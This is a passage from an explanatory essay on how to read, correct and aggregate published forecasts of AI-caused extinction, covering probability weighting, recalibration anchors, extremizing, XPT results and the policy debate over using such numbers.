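Without a reward for accuracy, people may put less thought into their answers. Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which paid methods outperformed unpaid ones. In an experiment by Sonnemans and Offerman, however, people who earned a fixed amount worked about as hard and judged about as well as those whose pay depended on the quadratic rule. Participants estimated how much of a wheel of fortune was blue, and could improve their estimates by asking for up to 20 time-consuming spins. People estimating the risk of extinction have no similar way to get useful information within minutes.

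If an analyst applied the payment correction to the AI Impacts survey anyway, its 5% median would become about 0.37%, almost exactly the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The match would be a coincidence and would not resolve the disagreement between the two groups, because the correction removes a distortion that the researchers' answers never contained.

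## Correcting numbers already collected

Most people who use estimates of AI risk did not collect them. They can't ask the respondents again in another format or offer a better reward, so they can only adjust the published number. Probability weighting seems to provide a way to do this, because anyone who knows the formula for how a probability was distorted can invert it.

### Running the 1992 formula backwards

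If the AI Impacts median of 5% is a decision weight, and the respondents weight losses as the median student did in 1992, then the underlying belief is the probability whose weight is 5%. With γ at 0.69, a 1% chance of a loss has a weight of 4.0% and a 2% chance has a weight of 6.2%, so the belief would be about 1.4%. The same calculation would reduce the XPT experts' 3% to 0.66% and the superforecasters' 0.38% to 0.03%.

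Other curves from the same literature give similar results for the larger numbers. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports an average log-odds slope of 0.68 across 812 estimates, and its other parameter implies an anchor of about 48%. The table compares that average line with the 1992 formula and with Prelec's curve. Prelec's curve uses an α of 0.77, which gives a 1% chance about the same weight as the 1992 formula does.

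| Stated probability | 1992 loss formula | Prelec's curve | Average line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 0.66% | 0.61% | 0.62% |
| 0.38% | 0.03% | 0.009% | 0.03% |

The agreement in the first two rows doesn't justify the correction. All three curves describe choices between gambles with known odds, and the AI researchers made no such choice. On the two-stage account, a stated 5% is the person's belief, so "correcting" it to 1.4% replaces that belief with a number less than a third as large.

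The results would be unreliable even if the respondents had been choosing between gambles. The correction puts two of the three stated probabilities below 1%, the lowest chance shown to the students in Tversky and Kahneman (1992). In the last row, Prelec's curve gives less than a third of the probability that either of the other two curves gives. A correction for one named person would be even less reliable. When the 1992 students valued the same gambles in successive sessions, the correlation between their valuations averaged only 0.55.

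The formula also raises high estimates. Roman Yampolskiy's 99% would become about 99.9%, while the AI safety leaders' median of 25% would fall only to 19%. Anyone who uses the formula to argue that people overestimate the risk from AI must also accept that the people with the highest estimates underestimate it.

Running the formula backwards does make sense for a number inferred from people's choices. If a researcher had inferred the 5% from what people would pay to avoid a disaster, after allowing for how they value money, the 5% would be a decision weight, and 1.4% would be a reasonable estimate of what they believe the probability to be. Forecasts that earn people money under a scoring rule need the separate correction that Offerman and colleagues devised.

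### Fitting a line to past forecasts

Recalibration is better founded, because it starts from the numbers people stated and what happened afterwards. An analyst takes a large set of forecasts with known outcomes and finds the log-odds line that best relates the stated probabilities to how often the events occurred. Inverting the line gives the correction:

logit(corrected) = (logit(stated) − (1 − s) × logit(anchor)) / s

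Suppose a panel has made many forecasts of 10% and 30%. The events it gave a 10% chance happened 4% of the time, and those it gave a 30% chance happened 23% of the time. A line with a slope of 0.7 and an anchor of 50% fits both results. If the panel now gives a new event of the same kind a 20% chance, the corrected figure is about 12%.

Unlike a weighting function borrowed from lottery experiments, this correction can be tested. The analyst can fit it to half of the record and check whether it improves the forecasts in the other half. Developers of automated forecasting systems already use the method. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, lists recalibration with a logistic curve among the adjustments worth making after a system produces a forecast.

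The method needs far more data for small probabilities. The line above maps a stated 1% to a true probability of about 0.14%. Among 1,000 forecasts of 1%, about ten events would happen if the panel were well calibrated, and one or two if it compressed its answers this much. Among 50 forecasts, the most likely result in either case is no events, so 50 forecasts are too few to tell the two cases apart.

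Analysts can fit the line to ordinary forecasts and extend it to lower probabilities, but only by assuming that the slope stays the same. The slope changed in Lichtenstein and colleagues' study of causes of death, where people compressed their estimates most for the rarest causes. Weather forecasters face a similar difficulty despite having much more data. State-of-the-art models of UK wind speeds are poorly calibrated for extreme winds, and training them to predict extremes better can make their ordinary forecasts worse.

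### The anchor decides the direction

Even when the slope is known, the correction depends on the anchor, the one probability that the line leaves unchanged. The table shows three published medians corrected with a slope of 0.7 and four anchors.

| Anchor | 0.38% becomes | 3% becomes | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.09% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 4.8% | 9.6% |
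| 0.1% | 0.67% | 12% | 22% |

Two analysts could agree on how strongly people compress probabilities but assume different anchors, so that one lowers the AI Impacts median to 1.5% and the other raises it to 9.6%. With an anchor of 1%, the same correction lowers the superforecasters' estimate and raises the experts'.

An anchor of 50% is appropriate only if about half of the events in question happen. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen some sign of rain. If they reacted too timidly to it, the corrected figure should be above 30%, further from the usual 20%. A correction that moves forecasts away from 50% would lower the figure instead.

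Unlike rain, extinction caused by AI has no recorded frequency to use as the anchor, and a substitute can give absurd results. An estimate based on how long other mammal species have lasted put the chance that humans die out by 2100 at about 1 in 13,000. With that as the anchor and a slope of 0.7, the AI Impacts median would become 46%. Few people would accept this figure, but the reasoning behind it is no worse than the reasoning that produces 1.5%, because both assume an anchor that no record of similar events supports.

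### Correcting a median and correcting a mean

If a correction keeps answers in the same order, the middle respondent stays in the middle, so an analyst can apply it directly to a published median. With a slope of 0.7 and an anchor of 50%, a median of 5% becomes 1.5% whatever the other answers were. An analyst can also correct a published threshold and keep the share of respondents at or above it. On the first AI Impacts extinction question, 47% of researchers answered 10% or more, so 47% would have corrected answers of about 4% or more.

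The correction can't be applied directly to a mean. Suppose three people answer 1%, 5% and 30%, which average 12%. Applying the correction to the 12% gives 5.5%. Applying it to each answer gives 0.14%, 1.5% and 23%, which average 8.2%. Correcting the mean of 16.2% on the AI Impacts question would therefore require every respondent's answer.

The shortcut for medians also assumes that everyone shares the same slope and anchor. If some respondents compress their answers more than others, the person with the middle answer may not have the middle belief, and no calculation from the published median alone can recover the median belief.

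### A correction that raised small probabilities

Yang and colleagues tested a correction of this kind. In their first experiment, 306 Americans saw made-up forecasts for a US Senate election that gave a candidate between a 10% and 90% chance of winning. Some read the forecast in words and others saw a histogram. For each forecast, participants chose ten times between a coin flip that paid 100 coins for heads and a bet that paid between 50 and 1,000 coins if the candidate won. Someone who began to prefer the bet when it paid 200 coins was acting as if the candidate had about a 25% chance.

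The fitted slopes, on a scale nearly indistinguishable from log odds, were 2.44 for text forecasts and 1.58 for histograms. This means participants treated small chances as even smaller, the opposite of what the 1992 formula describes. Yang and colleagues then inverted the fitted lines to adjust the forecasts they showed to 603 people. For example, when the candidate's true chance was 19%, the text forecast showed 41%. They tested two versions of the correction. The better one reduced the average gap between the true chance and the chance people acted on from 13 percentage points to 5 for text, and from 9 to 6 for histograms.

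This is good evidence that inverting a fitted line can help, but the line was fitted to similar people doing the same task. Yang and colleagues say researchers have to measure the slope and intercept separately for each subject. Even then, the correction didn't bring the slope all the way to 1, perhaps because people chose in different ways. In a sample of participants' explanations, about 42% described using both the probability and the size of the reward, while 47% mentioned only the probability.

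An analyst who ignored that advice and applied these lines to the AI Impacts median of 5% would get 20% with the line for histograms and 30% with the line for text. The 1992 loss formula instead gives 1.4%.

Yang and colleagues also had a different purpose from someone correcting a survey. They wanted to help readers make better decisions, and had no reason to think the original forecasts were wrong. They discuss the objection that showing an altered probability amounts to lying, and suggest showing the original and corrected forecasts together. A newspaper that printed 41% as the candidate's actual chance would misinform its readers, even if the number led them to bet well.

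### Pushing averages outwards

Forecasting researchers often make another correction, called extremizing. They average several people's forecasts and then move the average towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. Extremizing would lower the published estimates of AI extinction, and it has a good record in forecasting tournaments.

The argument for pushing an average forecast outwards is that forecasters may know different things. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), two experts start out thinking that an event has a 50% chance, and each moves to 67% after receiving some evidence. If they saw the same evidence, 67% is the right combined forecast. But suppose they are predicting the next toss of a coin that could have any bias, and each has seen a different toss come up heads. Together they have seen two heads, which makes the chance of another 75%. The average of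 their forecasts is still 67%, so it needs to move further from 50%.

Satopää and Ungar prove more generally that if several forecasters are each well calibrated but give different answers, any weighted average of their answers is too close to the usual frequency of the event. Medians tend to have the same problem. The result concerns groups, and a single forecaster's estimate can instead be too far from the usual frequency. An analyst who extremizes a survey's median therefore has no reason to extremize one person's estimate, such as Carlsmith's 5%.

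The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how the project averaged its forecasts on the log-odds scale, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then adjusted the result with an exponent estimated from the data. An exponent above 1 moves the average away from 50%, and one below 1 moves it closer. This method beat the alternatives in all four years and was up to 60% more accurate than a simple average of forecasts from a comparison group.

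Those tournaments asked about events such as elections and nuclear tests, most of them only months away. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, analysed 888,328 of the project's forecasts on 380 questions, made an average of 76 days before the question closed. About half were multiples of 10%, and 19% were exactly 0% or 100%. Friedman and colleagues replaced every 0% with 1% to avoid infinite penalties under a logarithmic scoring rule, so these scores can't show whether a forecaster can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000,000.

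They also rounded the forecasts to see how much accuracy was lost. Rounding everything from 0 to 14% to the middle of that range increased superforecasters' average error on those forecasts by 86%, so the differences between their small probabilities were informative. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding slightly raised the average error but slightly lowered the median error. Across the whole scale, the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal categories, each roughly nine percentage points wide. The estimates of 0.38%, 3% and 5% would all fall into the lowest category.

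Extremizing an extinction forecast would mean multiplying log odds far outside the range of this evidence. Multiplying them by 1.5, a value chosen only for illustration, would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% into about 1 in 4,200. Nothing in the tournament results shows that this is closer to the truth. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes extremizing as a push away from the forecasters' starting point, so if the superforecasters started below 0.38%, extremizing should raise their estimate.

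XPT participants also shared much of their evidence. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion. If one participant knew of an important argument, others had probably heard it too, so there was less unshared knowledge for extremizing to recover. The AI Impacts respondents answered separately, but they may have formed their opinions from many of the same papers and public arguments.

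Some statisticians object to the practice even for ordinary questions. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) calls such adjustments ad hoc, because they start from an average that doesn't fit how people make forecasts and then try to repair it. Researchers can use the fitted exponent to decide how far to push an average, but it does little to explain why the average was wrong. An analyst would need that explanation to apply the method to a question with no record.

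### What happened to the XPT's AI forecasts

Of the XPT's 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes, including some about AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to four AI results that later happened. Three are scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The table also shows those forecasts after recalibration with a slope of 0.7 and an anchor of 50%.

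| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | After correction | Experts | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 3.7% | 21.4% | 13% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 2.5% | 25% | 17% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 12% | 43.5% | 41% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.5% | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| Average | 9.7% | 4.7% | 24.6% | 19% |

The correction makes all eight forecasts worse. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, with each point worth $100, lowering the Olympiad forecast from 2.3% to 0.5% would have cost a superforecaster about $160. An analyst who applied the correction in 2022, assuming that small probabilities about AI must be exaggerated, would have increased the superforecasters' largest error.

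These results alone don't prove that every low probability about AI should go up. All four events happened, and a higher forecast always scores better for an event that happened. Many of the tournament's other questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, where a lower forecast would have scored better. The four AI results also aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them. A line fitted to so few independent results would be very uncertain.

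The errors seem to depend more on the subject than on the size of the probability. On climate technology, the participants expected too much progress. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. No single correction for optimism or caution about technology would have improved both sets of forecasts.

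The AI results are relevant to estimates of extinction risk mainly through the speed of progress. If rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely as slow progress does, as the Forecasting Research Institute panel believes, and slow progress is the only alternative, then raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% nearly doubles the total risk. In Carlsmith's chain, making it certain that powerful systems become possible and affordable would raise the final estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. Faster progress could raise it further by leaving less time for safety work. But an Olympiad medal provides little evidence about whether an AI system would seek power or whether people could stop it.

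Accuracy on the resolved questions had no significant correlation with estimates of long-term risks, and superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate overall. These results therefore give no reason to prefer an extinction estimate of 0.38% to one of 3%, or the reverse. But with only 38 questions, the test could easily have missed a modest relationship.

The record supports combining forecasts. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. There was weak evidence that the median beat the first rule and none that it beat the second. Neither rule is much help in forecasting extinction, because there is no trend to extend.

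More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. With an anchor of 50%, recalibration would lower both numbers.

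## Reading a published estimate and using it in a decision

No tested formula improves a published estimate of AI catastrophe, so anyone who uses the estimate has to work out what it describes. The table lists seven checks in the order to make them. If two figures differ on the first check, they are estimates of different things, and comparing them further is of little use.

| Check | Can push the figure up | Can push it down |
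|---|---|---|
| 1. Event and horizon | Counting disempowerment as well as extinction; a distant deadline or none; assuming that advanced AI arrives | Counting only extinction; a near deadline |
| 2. Who answered | People who took part because AI worries them | People who took part for other reasons and doubt that AI will matter much |
| 3. Response format | Whole percentages | "1 in X", especially after tiny reference risks |
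| 4. Reward | A quadratic scoring rule, if people weight probabilities or dislike risk | A prize for the top scorer only, or a payment that is worthless after extinction |
| 5. Zeros and round numbers | Entering 1% for anything smaller | Entering 0% for anything small |
| 6. Choice of average | The mean, if a few answers are very high | The geometric mean of the odds, if a few answers are tiny |
| 7. Spread | In a divided group, a few extra worried respondents | In a divided group, a few extra sceptical ones |

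The time horizon alone can change an estimate by orders of magnitude. The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, a 3,800-fold range from the same people. Assumptions can also change an estimate. In a follow-up question, superforecasters' median for 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they had to assume that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070.

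Journalists can misstate an estimate's time frame even when they are criticising the numbers. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade", then restates it as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. At a constant yearly risk, 10% over ten years is about 4% over four years.

### Zeros and round numbers

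Many respondents who answered 0% or 1% may have meant some other tiny probability, but this hardly affects a median of 5%, because a median depends only on the order of the answers. If 40% of respondents believed the risk was one in a million but entered 1%, the mean would rise by 0.4 percentage points and the median wouldn't change.

Rounding matters more for answers near the median. On the first AI Impacts extinction question, 47% of researchers answered 10% or more. If just over 3% more of the researchers had rounded up to 10% instead of down to 5%, the median would have doubled from 5% to 10%.

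The AI Impacts outcome question made very small answers awkward to give because its five percentages had to add up to 100. A researcher who gave the "extremely bad" outcome a one in a million chance would have had to enter 0.0001% and make the other four add up to 99.9999%.

### Three averages of the same answers

Suppose five people give the chance of an AI catastrophe as 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is 1% and the mean is 12.2%. The 50% answer accounts for more than four fifths of the mean. The geometric mean of the odds, which averages the answers on the log-odds scale, is about 1%.

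The table shows what happens when the lowest answer changes and the other four stay the same.

| Lowest answer | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 12.2% | 0.4% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 12.2% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 1% | 12.2% | 0 |

A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of the odds zero, unless someone else answers 100%, in which case the mean is undefined. Analysts sometimes replace zeros with a small number, but the number they choose largely decides the result. Here, replacing the zero with one in a million gives a mean four times as high as replacing it with one in a billion.

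Forecasters disagree about which average to use. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of the odds as the default, because it beat the mean and the median in two large comparisons. Baccelli and Stewart (2023) make a theoretical case for geometric averaging in *Support for Geometric Pooling*. They show that, under certain assumptions, it gives the same result as treating each opinion as evidence and updating by the rules of probability.

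*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary mean, partly because the geometric method can give probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric method gives each event 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, while the mean gives each a third. The mean also suits cases where one of several experts is right and nobody knows which.

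One reader of that essay replied with a lottery example. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain. Another reader kept the same numbers but changed the question to whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every variant of the COVID-19 virus. The tenth answer is a mistake in the lottery example but the only informed answer in the virus example, so you can't tell from the numbers alone which average is better.

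The median is the safest description of what a group said, because neither zeros nor a few careless answers can move it far. The mean is appropriate for expected losses if each answer is a serious possibility. The geometric mean is most useful for combining nonzero estimates from skilled forecasters on the kinds of question where it has a good record, which don't include extinction.

The choice of average can change the headline figure a lot. The 1.6% in Bates's competition essay, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, would have been 9.6% with the ordinary mean. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* advises publishing the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and the number of forecasts, which would let readers see how much the figure depends on that choice.

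### What a confidence interval leaves out

The XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% has a 95% confidence interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. The interval only shows how much the median might change with a different sample of similar people. It doesn't mean that superforecasters are 95% sure the risk is in that range.

The Forecasting Research Institute calculated such an interval in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* using the bootstrap, a common method. A computer draws thousands of new samples from the answers, allowing repeats, and finds the median of each. The interval covers the middle 95% of those medians. If 100 forecasters all answer 1%, every sample has a median of 1% and the interval runs from 1% to 1%, even if each forecaster thinks that anything from 0.001% to 20% is reasonable.

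Rounding can make the interval look more precise. In a discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader pointed out that when many people choose the same round number near the middle, most samples will have that number as their median. Quadrupling the number of forecasters would also roughly halve the interval's width without making any of them more certain.

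The interval doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed, either. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the superforecasters answered 1% or more, above the top of the interval. Another quarter gave answers that are indistinguishable from zero on the published graph.

### Reading the 5%

Three AI Impacts questions had a median of 5%. The first extinction question is the easiest to interpret, because respondents didn't have to assume anything or consider only extinction caused by a loss of control.

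The event includes permanent disempowerment and has no deadline, which should both raise the figure. About 15% of the researchers contacted took the survey. Checks on the respondents found little sign that worried people were overrepresented, so nonresponse could move the figure in either direction. Everyone answered in percentages. A "1 in X" format might have produced a much lower median, as it did with college graduates, but nobody has tried it on AI researchers.

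The $50 payment didn't depend on the answers, so it gave respondents no reason to distort them and little reason to think hard. Rounding could easily have made the median 10%, and the mean was 16.2%. The standard deviation was 23 percentage points, so the answers don't cluster meaningfully around 5%.

The figure justifies saying that "in 2023, at least half of the AI researchers who answered the question put the chance that AI will ever cause human extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment, at 5% or more." A policymaker can cite it as evidence that many people in the field take the danger seriously. It doesn't justify saying that "there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone". The third extinction question, which also had a median of 5%, is the right source for a claim about the next 100 years.

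### Reading the 0.38%

The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. That definition excludes disempowerment, so their estimate should be lower than one that includes it.

The participants had good records on short-range questions. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 19% of them dropped out of the tournament, compared with 51% of the experts. The participants could enter decimals, so the format didn't force them to round up to 1%, though percentages may still have encouraged higher answers than "1 in X" would have. The background material they received on AI risk may also have raised their answers, because it listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%.

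The organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, which could have pulled their own forecasts towards the median they expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who best predicted others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Giving them extra weight would therefore lower the overall estimate, but their skill at predicting other people's forecasts may not extend to predicting extinction.

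Some superforecasters answered exactly 0%, which makes the geometric mean of the odds zero unless someone replaces those answers, but doesn't affect the median. The two decimal places in 0.38% suggest more precision than the answers had. With an even number of answers, the median is halfway between the two middle ones, so middle answers of 0.25% and 0.5% would give 0.375%, which rounds to 0.38%.

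The figure supports the claim that in October 2022, after months of discussion, about half of a group of skilled short-range forecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% or less. It shows that people can study the experts' arguments at length and still consider extinction this century unlikely. It doesn't show that the risk is below 1%, or that superforecasters think so now, since they gave these answers a month before ChatGPT came out.

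### When a tenfold error changes a decision

Suppose a policy costs C and would remove a fraction f of the risk. If the probability of extinction is p and the loss is L, the policy is worth its cost when

p × f × L > C

The break-even probability is therefore C / (f × L). Suppose a government will spend up to $5 million to save one life, counts only the 8 billion people alive now, and thinks a $10 billion safety programme would remove a thousandth of the risk. The programme has to save 2,000 lives on average to justify its cost. If extinction were certain, it would save 8 million lives on average, so it breaks even at a risk of 2,000 in 8 million, or 0.025%.

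The table gives the break-even risk for programmes that differ only in cost. It also shows which ones are worth funding if the true risk is the superforecasters' 0.38%, a tenth of that, or ten times that.

| Cost | Break-even risk | At 0.038% | At 0.38% | At 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.025% | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| $100 billion | 0.25% | Don't buy | Buy | Buy |
| $1 trillion | 2.5% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy |
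| $10 trillion | 25% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

A tenfold error in the estimated probability, in either direction, would not change the decision on the cheapest or the most expensive programme. It could change the decision on the two in between, because their break-even risks fall within the range of uncertainty. A policymaker should therefore work out the break-even risk before arguing about the probability, and check whether serious estimates fall on both sides of it.

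The choice of average matters for the same reason. If the five answers from 0.01% to 50% were the only evidence, the $1 trillion programme would pass if the policymaker used their mean of 12.2% but fail if she used their median of 1%. The expected number of lives saved is proportional to the probability, so the mean is the right average as long as she considers all five answers equally plausible. If the respondent who answered 50% seems to have meant "no idea", that answer should get less weight.

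The effect of the policy is often as uncertain as the risk. If the programme removes only a ten-thousandth of the risk, every break-even figure in the table becomes ten times higher. A published probability may also allow for future safety work. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader gave the example of an asteroid that people would almost certainly deflect. The chance of disaster is then close to zero, but that is no argument for cancelling the deflection. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris propose asking how likely a catastrophe is under each policy. A policymaker could then use the difference between the answers in the calculation.

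People can sometimes agree on what to do while disagreeing about the probability. Participants in the XPT said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, even though their estimates of extinction differed eightfold.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep these probabilities out of policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to calculate it from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because physics and thousands of small impacts indicate how often large ones occur, but there is no such theory of how AI will develop or whether people will lose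 control of it. The third is personal judgment, but they say the judgments vary too much to be useful. The highest quarter of the XPT's AI experts answered 12% or more, at least 100 times what the lowest quarter of superforecasters answered.

They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't meet that standard. This applies most strongly to burdensome measures, such as restricting the open release of AI models.

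They think a good track record doesn't solve the problem, because it can hide a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, they calculate that showing the other forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and around a trillion under the quadratic rule.

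Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about events that aren't rare. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a chance below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough to detect exaggeration at this level under the logarithmic rule. But the test would still have to use events such as accidents and rare diseases, and a forecaster who does well on those may not do well on AI.

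Shendruk makes the argument more bluntly, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk argues that well-known researchers' estimates rest on reputation instead of data, and that combining baseless estimates only produces another. Averaging does cancel errors that differ from person to person, which is why the XPT's median forecast beat most individuals on questions that have resolved. But it can't remove errors that everyone shares, and nobody can measure how large those errors are in extinction forecasts.

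Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people will make claims about the future anyway, and that words such as "negligible" are even harder to interpret than numbers. Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, also values seeing estimates change. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure reached 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, when newspapers were still confidently predicting both outcomes. Russia invaded on 24 February. One successful forecast of an event weeks away is weak evidence about the reliability of extinction forecasts, but it shows what a number can add when articles conflict.

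Numbers also make it possible to find inconsistencies in someone's beliefs that would be hidden if they described each probability as "very unlikely". Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a major AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the risk to 1 in 1,000 if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent because a 1% chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk is already 1 in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total.

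Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. This is sensible for measures that take few resources, like the first row of the table. However, they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. A reader of their essay argued that probabilities too uncertain to justify restrictions are also too uncertain to rule restrictions out, and that a policy should be tested against high estimates as well as low ones. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to limit freedom bears the burden of proof, which is a principle about government that better forecasts would not settle.

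They add that anyone who does use the XPT should trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, because forecasting specialists usually outperform subject experts. The tournament's own results don't support this preference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate.

### One probability for losses of very different sizes

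Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, has a different objection: even an accurate probability can be the wrong thing to know. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, distinguish the probability that a loss exceeds some threshold K from the expected loss beyond it. When the loss itself is the measure of harm, the expected loss is

K × P(loss > K) + the sum of P(loss > x) over all x above K

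Forecasters in a tournament estimate only P(loss > K), the probability that the loss exceeds a threshold K. The expected loss from outcomes above K is K × P(loss > K) plus the expected loss beyond K. If the distribution has a fat tail, meaning enormous losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore, the second term can be much larger than the first.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills more than 10 million people. If the probability of exceeding a given death toll falls eightfold each time the toll doubles, the expected number of deaths from such pandemics is about 150,000. If the probability falls by about 30% with each doubling, up to a limit of 8 billion deaths, the expected number is about 5.6 million. A forecast of 1% could be correct in both cases, but it wouldn't show the 37-fold difference in expected deaths. Taleb and colleagues' figures for real pandemics and wars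 imply that the probability falls by less than half with each doubling, which is closer to the second case.

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers defend forecasting tournaments against an earlier attack by Taleb's group. The superforecasting programme mostly asked about events with a 10% to 90% chance, and the three accept that nobody has tested whether its methods work on very rare ones. Within that range, better forecasters give better warnings. On illustrative curves loosely based on tournament results, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats raise a false alarm in 16% of the cases where there is no threat, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters who catch the same share.

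Tetlock and colleagues also ask what a prudent president would have done in 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues reply by asking whether moving the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% has ever made a practical difference. In either case, the new probability changes a decision if it crosses the break-even point. A jump from 1% to 10% will do that for many more policies than a rise from 15% to 17%.

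Taleb's objection is much stronger for catastrophe than for extinction. The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, which could mean 800 million deaths or nearly 8 billion, so the expected loss can't be calculated from its probability alone. The death toll from extinction is fixed, at least if one counts only people alive at the time. Multiplying the probability of extinction by the population therefore gives the expected loss, but the probability may be wrong.

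### Rounding tiny probabilities up

The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris describe an argument made by some supporters of the precautionary principle, which favours avoiding possible disasters even without firm evidence. If forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, the argument goes, society should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as though it were 0.001%.

Averaging the two probabilities partly supports this. If they are equally plausible, their mean is about 0.0005%, which is half the higher figure and 500 times the lower one. But if there is just a 1% chance that the higher figure is right, the mean is about 0.000011%, which is 11 times the stated forecast and far short of a thousand times. How far to round up depends on how often forecasters make this mistake, and the argument includes no estimate of that.

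Stan Pinsent, replying to the institute, suspects that people usually overestimate very small probabilities. They seldom think about chances as small as 0.000001%, so they are more likely to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than the reverse. A few estimates that are too low would also have little effect on the XPT's results, because it reports medians. His view is plausible for percentages, but participants in the 1977 experiments who gave odds of a million to one were wrong about one time in ten, so tiny probabilities can also be far too low.

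Tetlock and colleagues object that extreme precaution has no natural stopping point. Someone can imagine a worst case for almost any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, and without some judgment of how likely each story is, whoever tells the most frightening one can block the technology. Even the strictest supporter of precaution has to dismiss some stories as too far-fetched, which means judging their probability. Rounding up also does harm when it blocks something useful. Banning a technology with a one in 100 million chance of causing a disaster could be more dangerous than allowing it if the technology would have helped prevent a likelier disaster.
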